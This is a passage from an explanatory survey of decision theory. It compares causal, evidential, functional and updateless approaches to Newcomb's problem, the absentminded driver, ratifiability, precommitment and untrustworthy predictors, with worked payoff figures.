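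EDT already treats your act as evidence that your copy does the same. An evidentialist who also uses thirding therefore counts the copy's contribution twice and one-boxes at any accuracy above about 0.50025. That threshold is too low, so EDT works better with halfing. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) likewise pairs CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halfing. None of this shows which rule gives the right probability. A halfer can reasonably object that a causalist who adopts thirding for its better payoffs is choosing a belief for its results.

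### The absentminded driver

The match between CDT and the best policy is an instance of a general theorem about people who cannot tell which of several decisions they are making. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) proved it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, with forgetful rather than simulated people in mind. In their main example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and he knows that at either one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. If he cannot randomise, his best policy is never to exit, which has a payoff of 1. If he can randomise, his best policy is to leave at each exit with probability 1/3, which has an average payoff of 4/3.

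Suppose he has adopted this policy and comes to an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so by thirding he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. The expected payoffs are

leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

driving on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The bracketed term is his expected payoff if he is at the first exit and follows his policy at the next one. Since the two acts are worth the same, he has no reason to abandon the policy. This makes the policy *ratifiable*, meaning that under CDT, a chooser who expects to follow it can expect no gain from deviating.

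Under halfing, the driver assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Driving on then has an expected payoff of 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he would abandon the best policy as soon as he reached an exit. The only policy a halfing causalist could stick to is leaving about 26% of the time, which has an average payoff of 1.316, compared with 1.333 for the best policy.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that with thirding the best policy is always ratifiable. To see why, imagine making a tiny change to a policy. The change will hardly ever alter two decisions in the same game, so its effect on the average payoff is a sum over positions: how often the chooser is in each position, multiplied by the effect of changing one decision there. Thirding's probabilities are proportional to how often the chooser is in each position. So

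CDT's gain from an act = (slope of the average payoff as the policy moves towards that act) / (average number of decisions).

At the best policy, no small change raises the average payoff, so CDT finds nothing to gain.

The theorem requires the driver to suppose that if he deviates now, he will still follow the old policy at the other exit. If he supposed that he would do the same thing at both exits, the only policy he could stick to with thirding would be leaving with probability 5/9, and his average payoff would fall to about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein found both assumptions intuitively appealing and thought neither was valid in every case. The choice is easier for a causalist in Newcomb's problem, because CDT already holds fixed what the copy does.

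They were also undecided between thirding and halfing, although they showed that halfing can be exploited. Suppose a fair coin determines whether you face a decision once or twice, and each time somebody offers you a bet that wins $1.10 if you face the decision once and loses $1 if you face it twice. A halfer who judges each bet separately will always accept, winning $1.10 half the time and losing $2 the other half, for an average loss of 45 cents. But this exploit works only on halfers who judge the bets separately. A halfer who follows EDT will refuse, because accepting now means accepting both times.

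The converse of the theorem is false, because a ratifiable policy can be bad. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, someone chooses between left and right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Going right both times is best, but going left both times is also ratifiable, because changing only one of the two choices does not help. Computer scientists call a ratifiable policy a *CDT equilibrium*. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), every game in which players forget things has at least one. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes the concept as particularly suitable for optimisation algorithms, since it requires checking only one deviation at a time. Finding the best policy is harder, because it means finding the highest point of a polynomial that may have many peaks.

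### Predictors that run no simulation

So far the chooser's policy has affected the predictor only through exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causalist can reach the ex ante optimal policy when there may be no copies. They describe the link between chooser and predictor with a *dependence function*, F(p), which in Newcomb's problem is the probability of a one-box forecast when the chooser one-boxes with probability p. For the coin-tossing predictor, F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. The function describes how the chooser expects the forecast to vary with the policy, but not why it varies.

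Sometimes the chooser can treat the predictor as if it had sampled their choice several times and applied a rule to the results. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible only if F is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. When there are just two acts, it is possible exactly when F is constant or is a polynomial that stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does. The function 4p(1 − p) fails this test. It describes a predictor that never forecasts one-boxing for a committed two-boxer and always forecasts it for someone who tosses a fair coin. However many samples the predictor takes from the coin-tosser, they will sometimes all be two-boxing, and the predictor cannot then distinguish the coin-tosser from the committed two-boxer.

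If F is continuous but fails the test, sampling can still approximate it as closely as one likes, and the best policies for the approximations converge on the best policies for the original problem. This supports the best policy less than it may seem to, because adding small wiggles to the approximations can make almost any policy the limit of ratifiable ones. The best policy is special because it is such a limit whichever approximations one uses.

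The most general method, which Cooper and colleagues call "Generalised Generalised Thirding", involves no simulations and works whenever F is differentiable (has a definite slope everywhere). The chooser assigns some probability to being each part of the world that depends on their policy. This probability is proportional to how often that part acts and to a weight that reflects how strongly it responds to small changes in the policy. With these beliefs, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small change to it would raise the average payoff. The best policy is therefore always ratifiable, as it is with exact copies.

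Their main example is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate by keeping quiet or to defect by testifying. Dorothea decides once. Theodora decides on two separate awakenings, with no memory of the first, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora does. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

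F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea on each awakening and then did what most of them did with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six copies and one real Dorothea, so by thirding Dorothea is a copy with probability 6/7. Her average payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which gives the following results:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Average payoff | Ratifiable? |
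|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68, the lowest possible | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 2.19, the highest possible | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The theorems guarantee that CDT permits the best policy, but in this case CDT also permits the worst. The worst policy is ratifiable because Dorothea is indifferent between her two acts there, just as she is at the best policy. Unlike the best policy, though, it is unstable. If she came to expect slightly more cooperation from her copies, she would want to cooperate more, and if she expected slightly less, she would want to defect. Always defecting is stable, so a causalist who expected to defect would keep defecting.

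### Three copies and a majority vote

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Neal considers a predictor that cannot simulate people perfectly, so it runs three simulations of the chooser and forecasts whatever most of them do. He assumes that the copies differ only because the chooser deliberately randomises, and leaves aside cases in which, say, one copy gets distracted. If everyone one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability

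q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real chooser receives on average

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

The best policy is to one-box with probability 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 games. It pays $1,000,000.08 on average, eight cents more than always one-boxing. The extra $1,000 from taking both boxes is worth about 17 cents a game, and the risk that two of the three copies do the same and leave the box empty costs about 8 cents. Neal thinks that even this small gain refutes the idea that you and your copies are one person who must always make the same choice.

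Halfing and thirding agree in this case, because the number of copies is always three. You are a copy with probability 3/4. A copy's choice makes a difference only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). So, assuming that a copy wants the real chooser to have the money,

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This is zero at p = 0.99983, so the best policy is ratifiable. Neal adds that it is stable, since a chooser who drifted slightly away from it in either direction would want to return. But the formula also has a value at p = 0, which is −$250. If you expect every copy to take both boxes, your one vote cannot change the majority, and all that one-boxing can do is lose you $1,000 if you are real. Always two-boxing is therefore ratifiable as well:

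| Probability of one-boxing | Average payoff | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000.00 | Yes |
| 0.00017 | $999.92 | Yes, but unstable |
| 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | Yes |
| 1 | $1,000,000.00 | No |

This is a problem for Neal's conclusion that CDT gives the correct answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, CDT permits both a policy worth about a million dollars and one worth a thousand, and it offers no way to choose between them because each chooser controls only one vote. *Imperfect-Recall Games* warns that calculations of this type can give unreasonable figures for policies far from the one the player expects to follow. Here, if you expect always to two-box and project the slope of your average payoff to always one-boxing, you would predict a payoff of $0 instead of $1,000,000.

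Neal could reply that hardly anyone would get stuck. Anyone who thinks they have more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of one-boxing sees a gain from one-boxing, and further reflection will lead them to the best policy. This is a fair point about undecided people, but those most likely to be almost certain of two-boxing are causal decision theorists who have accepted the usual argument for years, the people the simulation argument was meant to persuade.

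More copies also make it easier to get stuck always two-boxing. When the prediction is a majority vote of 101 copies, the best policy is to one-box about 70% of the time, which earns nearly $290 more than always one-boxing. But anyone who expects to one-box less than about 30% of the time will now see a gain in two-boxing, and will end up always doing it.

If the chooser cannot randomise, the result is worse for CDT. If the three simulations are perfect and all do the same thing, always one-boxing earns a million dollars, but only two-boxing is ratifiable, because no single vote could change the outcome. A causalist who would one-box against a predictor that ran one perfect simulation would therefore two-box against a predictor that ran three and took a vote. Neal says that it would make no sense to run several simulations that always agree, which is true if the only aim is to predict. But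 a predictor might do it to guard against computer faults, and it would be strange if that precaution made two-boxing rational.

EDT does not automatically do better than CDT. Neal points out that the two give the same figures if you already know the probability with which you and your copies one-box, because the act you select then tells you nothing about what they do. An evidentialist who was certain of always two-boxing would also get stuck two-boxing. But if the choice of a policy is itself evidence of the copies' policy, an evidentialist can compare the policies directly and choose the one worth $1,000,000.08. CDT has no corresponding step. A causalist could add a rule that one should expect to follow the best of the ratifiable policies. This would give the right result in this case, but the rule ranks policies by their ex ante value, and nothing in CDT explains why a chooser who controls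 only one act should care about that value.

### Where the method fails

Cooper and colleagues identify cases in which CDT does not even permit the best policy. One kind involves a predictor whose behaviour changes abruptly. Suppose that a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees any chance, however small, that you will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow that policy, you can infer that the wine is safe. If you are the real chooser, you would gain by drinking it. If you are somehow part of the demon's forecast, your choice does not matter, because the real chooser will not drink the wine whether or not it is poisoned. CDT therefore tells you to drink, as long as you give some probability to being real and none to situations that your policy rules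 out.

They also consider a dependant that rounds your probability down, say to the nearest hundredth. Any rule for self-locating belief that always permits the best policy in such cases must also permit every other policy that gives both acts some chance, so CDT with such a rule would permit the right answer along with nearly every other one.

How much these cases matter depends on how the predictor works. A predictor that samples your choices cannot distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in a billion, so such a tiny change in probability cannot make its behaviour jump. Nozick's predictor does jump, because of its rule against randomising, and so does a predictor that always forecasts the likelier act. Cooper and colleagues note that a predictor with access to an agent's source code might calculate the agent's probabilities directly. They tried letting the chooser imagine setting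 the whole probability from inside such a predictor, but found an example in which the best policy is then not ratifiable.

A different difficulty arises if you and your copy cannot randomise independently. In a game that Cooper and colleagues adapt from earlier work, you may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or pay nothing and take neither. The predictor simulates you and puts $3 in whichever box the copy does not take, or in a random box if the copy takes neither. If you and the copy choose boxes by tossing separate coins, you win $3 half the time, for an average profit of 50 cents. But if you share one coin toss, as two runs of a program would if they started from the same random seed, you will always take the box the copy took. That box is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. CDT rejects this policy because, whatever you believe about the copy, at least one box has an even chance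 or better of holding $3, so paying $1 for it looks profitable. Allowing for the chance that you are the copy does not solve this unless you are certain that you are.

For Newcomb's problem, the most important objection is that the weights may not be real beliefs about who one is. Someone who knows that a predictor runs copies has an ordinary reason to wonder whether they are one. When there are no copies, the weights come from the slope of the dependence function, and many different weights are acceptable. In a second version of the twins' story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, and the best policy is always to cooperate. One of Cooper and colleagues' methods gives her a 5/6 probability of being Theodora and another gives her 2/3, but both make cooperation ratifiable. If these were real beliefs about who she is, it would be odd for the choice between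 them to make no difference. They look more like a way of making CDT's sums agree with the ex ante calculation.

A causalist who accepts the method also has to accept it in cases where CDT was supposed to differ from EDT. The dependence function can describe any part of the world that varies with the chooser's policy, whatever the cause, including Neal's statistical predictor and his lesion that affects people's decision rule. In the lesion case, smokers would have to give some probability to being the lesion, and would then give up smoking to prevent the lesion.

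## Choosing a policy before the prediction is made

Cooper and colleagues make CDT's recommendations match the best policy by adjusting choosers' beliefs about who they are. A simpler approach is to commit to the policy before the predictor gathers its evidence. Under both CDT and EDT, a chooser at that stage should commit to taking one box. Under CDT, committing later is worthless. Several theories are designed to remove this dependence on timing by having choosers act as if they had committed in time.

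### Before and after the scan

Suppose you learn on Monday that you will face the boxes on Friday. The predictor will scan your brain on Tuesday and fill the boxes on Thursday, and its forecasts are right 99% of the time. You can commit to one-boxing by giving a friend $5,000, which she will return only if you take one box. If you do this on Monday, Tuesday's scan will probably show that you are going to one-box. One-boxers can expect $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, a causalist should be willing to pay up to the difference, $979,000, to make it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) that even causal decision theorists accept this.

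On Wednesday the boxes are still empty, but the predictor has already scanned you, and you can no longer change what the scan shows. Committing now would only stop you from taking the extra $1,000. A causalist therefore benefits from committing only before the predictor gathers its evidence, which may be well before it fills the boxes. An evidentialist still plans to one-box, and would pay for the commitment on Wednesday if something, such as a glimpse of the contents, might change their mind.

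If the predictor works from your DNA at birth, the deadline passed before you could make any decision. Compared with two-boxing, a commitment to one-box is then worth:

| Day of the commitment | CDT, brain scan on Tuesday | CDT, DNA at birth | EDT, either predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $979,000 | −$1,000 | $979,000 |
| Wednesday | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $979,000 |

The EDT figures assume that nothing you know about yourself screens off your choice from the forecast.

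Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use commitments to argue that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion in a way that matters to the decision. They imagine offering a causalist two binding agreements, one to take a single box, starting before the prediction, and one to give up smoking, starting before the cancer spreads. The causalist will sign the first, because it makes the million more likely, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for their health. But this difference is an ordinary causal one, and it disappears if the predictor uses DNA, because the causalist would then refuse both agreements. To justify one-boxing in that case, Yudkowsky and Soares need a kind of dependence that is not causal.

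### The agent that CDT would build

A computer program that can edit its own code can commit easily by replacing its decision rule. Yudkowsky infers that an AI that would two-box will rewrite itself to one-box if it expects to face Newcomb's problem. If it does not know which games it will face, it will choose a replacement rule that does well in such games generally. Researchers call the result "Son-of-CDT".

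In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), a reader called dxu points out a gap in this new rule. CDT selects the rule for its effects, and a rewrite can't affect the past, so the new agent still ignores correlations that existed before the rewrite. An AI that rewrites itself on Wednesday will one-box against a predictor that reads its code on Thursday, but it will two-box against one that copied its code on Tuesday, even if Tuesday's code was enough to foresee both the rewrite and the eventual choice. Similarly, if Carlsmith's selfish twins part on Monday and rewrite themselves on Wednesday, each will still take the thousand instead of sending the other a million.

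Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and they object that CDT recommends its own replacement. According to them, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that rational choice can be inconsistent over time. Carlsmith gives a reason not to be too impressed by self-modification. If a rich superintelligence paid people millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false. A rule can therefore be worth adopting without being correct. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that adopting a one-boxing rule is different from taking this bribe, which they try to do by comparing theories only on problems they consider fair.

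Some philosophers had already tried to extend the benefits of commitment to people who never made one. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) reviews several attempts. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to the best plan they resolved to follow, but someone who first hears of the game after the prediction has made no resolution and will take both boxes. Under Christopher Meacham's theory, you follow the strategy you would have bound yourself to, given the beliefs you had before you had any evidence. Greene sees a problem with the causal version of this theory, because someone without any evidence doesn't know the date and so can't tell whether the prediction has already been made. Against a nearly perfect predictor, they should bind themselves to one-boxing only if the chance that the prediction is still to come exceeds about 1 in 1,000, and it is hard to say what that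 chance would be.

### Choosing what a procedure recommends

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) avoids the question of when the agent chooses its policy. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. Other things, including a predictor's model of the agent, may depend on the same function. The agent asks which output would have the best results, given that everything that depends on the function would change with that output.

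The theory can share a general formula with EDT and CDT. The expected utility of an act a, after observations x, is

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o),

where U(o) is the utility of an outcome o, and P(a ↪ o; x) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does a. EDT uses the conditional probability here, and CDT changes only the act and its effects. In FDT the chooser supposes that the function's output changes, along with everything that *subjunctively depends* on it.

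Yudkowsky and Soares explain this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. If both are also pink, that match is only a coincidence, because buying a green calculator in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

A predictor that models your decision procedure is like the second calculator. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 under FDT and two-boxing $11,000, whether the predictor made its model last week or before you were born. A lesion, by contrast, contains no model of your decision procedure, so FDT gives cancer the same probability whether or not you smoke, and recommends smoking if you enjoy it. EDT without the tickle defence recommends one-boxing and abstaining, and CDT recommends two-boxing and smoking. FDT is meant to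 recommend the better choice in both problems, which is to one-box and to smoke.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), a related theory associated with Wei Dai, ranks policies, which are rules that assign an act to everything the agent might observe. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value under its *prior*, the probabilities it held before observing anything, and follows that policy whatever it sees. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to have FDT choose policies, although most of their examples do not require it.

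An updateless agent can still respond to information, because it uses its prior to evaluate policies, and a policy can assign different acts to different discoveries. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has learned that they now prefer hummus, should not choose avocado because of an old belief. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends such theories, replies that the best policy is to eat whichever you turn out to like.

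### Two transparent boxes

The difference between updateless choice and EDT shows when both boxes are transparent. In a version due to Gary Drescher, the predictor puts in the million if it expects you to leave the $1,000 on seeing that both boxes are full. At 99% accuracy, the possible policies have these values:

| Policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 if the other box is full, take it if the other box is empty | $990,010 |
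| Always leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Always take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 if the other box is full, leave it if the other box is empty | $10,010 |

FDT and UDT recommend the policy in the top row. Under that policy, if you see the million, you take only the large box and leave the visible $1,000. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, so their followers will usually find the large one empty.

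What you should do when you see an empty box depends on the predictor's exact rule. If it puts in the million only when it expects you to leave the $1,000 whatever you see, the best policy is always to leave the $1,000. About one time in a hundred, you will then get nothing when you could have taken $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causalists and evidentialists would both commit to leaving the $1,000 if they had enough warning. They see no reason why leaving it should be rational only after a ritual or a deposit with a friend. They also compare the game to Derek Parfit's case of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will take the hitchhiker to town only if the hitchhiker is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, but that someone who sees two full boxes should take both. In each case, the person chooses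 whether to give up $1,000 after receiving a benefit that depended on a prediction that they would.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that gratitude and the horror of the desert may explain the different reactions. Carlsmith removes the moral element by making the driver an unconscious AI system that demands that you burn the money, then destroys itself before you can. Someone who would still burn it is probably following the policy, while someone who would now keep it was probably honouring a promise in the original case and has no similar reason to leave $1,000 in a transparent box.

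### Suspecting that you are the copy

The simulation argument can also lead a causalist to leave the $1,000, since the million they see may be part of the simulation. If the predictor fills the real box only when the copy leaves the $1,000, someone disposed to take both boxes who sees a million can be sure they are the copy, because the real box would be empty.

This method works only with some predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use notes on scratch paper, which give the agent no reason to wonder whether they are simulated. Under FDT, even someone certain they are real should leave the $1,000, because the notes would have been different if their decision procedure had a different output. For the same reason, FDT recommends that Carlsmith's selfish twins cooperate.

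### When the prediction is imperfect

A predictor's errors weaken subjunctive dependence but don't eliminate it. Suppose the predictor works out your procedure's output correctly with probability t, and otherwise guesses by tossing a coin. Changing the output from two-boxing to one-boxing then raises the chance of finding the million by t. With opaque boxes, FDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing if t exceeds 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to an accuracy above 0.5005. In Drescher's transparent game, FDT's accuracy threshold is only about 0.50025, because someone who follows the best policy can still take the $1,000 if the large box is empty.

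At 51% accuracy, leaving the $1,000 when the box is full is worth $510,490 on average, and always taking it is worth $491,000, so FDT still recommends leaving it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this recommendation partly by saying that people who would take everything hardly ever see the million. This is true at 99% accuracy, but 49% of them find a full box and get $1,001,000 when accuracy is only 51%. It is then much harder to believe that they are making a mistake.

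The accuracy R also does not determine t. A predictor that relies on people's nationality might be right 80% of the time without modeling anyone's reasoning. If t is zero in that case, FDT recommends two-boxing, even though it recommends one-boxing against a predictor that models your reasoning and is right only 51% of the time.

### Whether the predictor runs your procedure

MacAskill thinks this distinction undermines FDT. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only where you are from. The predictor could instead rely on your past choices, or paint the transparent box your favourite colour so that you find it hard to leave. None of these methods involves running your decision procedure. On the most natural reading, FDT treats the predictions as merely correlated with your choice and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill argues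 that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked, so a theory that recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem has lost much of its motivation.

Demski accepts two-boxing in some of these cases. He distinguishes problems in which the choice is merely evidence about the prediction from problems in which the prediction depends on the chooser's decision function. Neal reaches the same verdicts on the opaque game, two-boxing against a predictor that uses categories and one-boxing against a predictor that simulates him. MacAskill's example will not trouble anyone who shares those intuitions. But many people one-box because the predictor has a good record, and the theory often conflicts with their judgments.

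Demski also suggests that the dependence may extend further than it first appears. Perhaps a tenth of Scots read a fairy tale as children that influences how they approach the problem. If your procedure had a different output, theirs might too, which could slightly change what the predictor expects of Scots. Demski thinks such a link may be too weak to matter. With the usual sums, however, a 1 in 1,000 effect on the forecast is enough to change FDT's recommendation. Nobody has an account of subjunctive dependence precise enough to settle such a case.

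MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly. In his example, a physical condition causes people to one-box and also causes money to appear in the box. FDT ignores this correlation and recommends two-boxing. If somebody instead inspects the condition, predicts the choice from it and puts in the money accordingly, hardly anything has changed, but FDT switches to one-boxing if this person counts as a predictor of the right kind. Demski replies that every theory based on expected value has points where a small change reverses its advice. This is true, but the two options are normally worth almost the same near such a point, whereas in MacAskill's example one-boxing goes from losing $1,000 relative to two-boxing to gaining nearly $1,000,000. Demski's reply therefore works only if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. The advantage of one-boxing would then be t × $1,000,000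 − $1,000, where t is the degree of dependence, and it would rise gradually as the predictor became more like a model of the chooser.

There may also be no fact about whether two systems are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign wherever ours would not, and omits it wherever ours would put one. It could be computing the negative of each sum, or the same sums in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". MacAskill sees no further fact that would decide between these descriptions. Demski calls this a big challenge but says he needs such facts anyway, because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes. Neal's simulation argument also assumes that a computation can be conscious, so a causalist who relies on that argument cannot easily deny that there are facts about which computation a system performs.

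The most technical objection to FDT is that it requires the agent to reason from a mathematical falsehood. If a function returns one-boxing for a given input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, yet the agent must consider what would happen if it returned something else. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) have the agent suppose that every implementation of the function would change together. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a falsehood, and regard this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

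This is serious because, as Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory*, mathematicians reason from a false assumption until they reach a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that method, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the box would be empty and would also contain a million. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians can reason sensibly about unproved statements that may turn out to be impossible, so the difficulty is technical.

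Schwarz proposes a simpler supposition: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." That supposition could be true or false without any change to mathematics. Using it would make the theory's meaning clearer, although one would still have to say what else would change if the agent were of a different kind.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that FDT is too vague to give real recommendations and that its supposed recommendations are implausible. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) accepts that FDT's definitions may be faulty but argues that better-defined variants can do what FDT was meant to do.

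### Accepting a known loss

Even a precise version of FDT would face another objection from Schwarz. Someone who sees a million in one box and a thousand in the other knows what each act will pay, and FDT recommends the act that pays less. Schwarz gives a similar example in which you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

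MacAskill turns this objection into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, when you know for certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the act with the best result. In his example, you choose between two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor expected you to take the right-hand one. You can see the bomb, and a note confirms the prediction. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death.

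Demski defends this recommendation by evaluating the policy before the prediction is made. A person who always goes left nearly always finds no bomb and saves $100. If the predictor's chance of error is 10⁻²⁴, this policy has the higher expected value unless death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compares someone who finds the bomb to a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. The comparison is imperfect because the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live, while a gambler who has lost can no longer withdraw.

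The example also doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation saw. A commenter on MacAskill's critique notes that if the simulated chooser saw no bomb, it would have gone left. A real chooser who sees a bomb then knows the predictor made a mistake, and UDT recommends paying the $100. If the simulation did see a bomb, the chooser might be the simulation. A person who cares only about their own survival would still pay, since a simulation has nothing to lose. But UDT assigns value to whole histories of the world, without marking anyone in them as "me", so it cannot represent this kind of selfishness. That selfishness may be part of why going left seems absurd to many people.

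Levinstein and Soares's account of dependence suggests a more radical reply. If the predictor is perfect, nobody can see a full box and then take both, so the supposedly guaranteed $1,001,000 is impossible. But Schwarz and MacAskill stipulate predictors that occasionally fail, so the people in their examples can exist and still need advice.

Demski's defence raises the further question of how much knowledge a chooser should set aside. Carlsmith discusses a game in which a predictor commits to a rule before learning whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even. If it is odd, the predictor will ask you for $1,000. If it is even, the predictor will give you $1 million, provided it expects you would have paid had the digit been odd. Someone who does not know the digit should commit to paying, which is worth $499,500 on average. If the digit turns out to be odd and the predictor asks for the money,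 a chooser who evaluates the policy without using the digit pays, while one who uses it keeps the $1,000.

There may never have been a time when you knew about the offer but could not have worked out the digit. Carlsmith asks whether you should reason from your childhood beliefs, which may have included a religion you now reject, or as a mind that does not yet know basic logic. He does not think violating Guaranteed Payoffs is a decisive objection, but he has no answer to this question. Until someone answers it, updateless theories give clear advice only in problems that specify the prior.

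### Testing theories by experiment

Greene thinks that decision theorists should settle such disputes the way pharmacologists test drugs. They should describe what the chooser believes, imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and work out the average results. The chooser has unlimited time to think, and nobody may reward or punish the chooser simply for following a particular theory, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu treatment would not show that the treatment is ineffective.

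The result depends on what the experimenter varies. If the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, people who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If the experimenter varies the theory that people follow, and lets the predictor respond, followers of a one-boxing theory usually get the million in both versions. In the smoking lesion, neither the act nor the theory affects who gets cancer, so Susan should smoke. Greene concludes that the disagreement about Newcomb's problem is really about which variable to study. He prefers to vary theories, because he finds it odd that being rational should leave someone worse off once differences in ability, belief and luck are gone.

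Causalists have long answered that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to act irrationally, and that the reward does not make the act rational. Yudkowsky quotes a passage by Joyce in which Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and Irene refuses it and becomes rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were more like Irene, but she envies only Irene's options, since Irene had a million dollars available and she did not. Rachel thinks that she chose correctly given what was available to her.

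Yudkowsky replies that the predictor does not care how people reason. A game would be unfair if it paid only people who chose the last option in alphabetical order because it came last. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, for whatever reason, and Rachel was free to be such a person. Greene agrees that the predictor is not rewarding irrationality as such, but thinks causalists should accept that rational people will end up poorer in this game. Yudkowsky's correction does not defeat Joyce's argument, because Rachel can say that she had the worse options without claiming that anyone penalised her for being rational.

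MacAskill objects that theories of how to act are not rivals to theories of what sort of agent to be, so a causalist can recommend two-boxing as an act and one-boxing as a disposition. MacAskill adds that the best disposition depends on what the world is like. If a community burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be better to follow a different theory. Greene's ban on punishing theories by name excludes that example, but not every case in which FDT does badly.

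Schwarz gives an example about having children. You are sure that having a child would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, so it recommends that you have one. A causalist stays childless and has a better life. One commenter on Schwarz's post objects that your father's choice cannot have been the same, because his existence did not depend on it. Schwarz replies that he assumed only that you have reason to believe it was the same. Greene's test would require that belief to be true, so the example counts against FDT only if someone can describe a consistent family history in which it is.

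The problem of timing returns in Greene's own test, which begins only when an agent can first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect the result. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would measure the success of whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. His test therefore doesn't support one-boxing against a predictor that uses DNA from birth. Recommending one-boxing in that case requires either EDT or a kind of non-causal dependence for which FDT still lacks a definition.

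## Predictors that lie or cheat

Every recommendation so far assumes that the predictor follows the rule it announces. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, made this easy to accept by stipulating that the chooser knows the predictor is friendly. You have less reason to trust a stranger who offers you a million dollars for leaving a thousand on the table. The stranger may have made up the record of past successes, or may wait until you have chosen to fill the box, leave it empty for everybody, or reward people who take both boxes.

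### Break-even probabilities

Under EDT, a lie matters only if it changes the difference between a one-boxer's chance of finding the million and a two-boxer's. CDT's recommendation depends on whether the act affects the contents of the opaque box. Suppose the predictor tells one of these lies with the probability shown, and otherwise is honest and has accuracy R. As before, K is the sum in the transparent box and M is the sum that may be in the opaque one, and K/M is normally 0.001.

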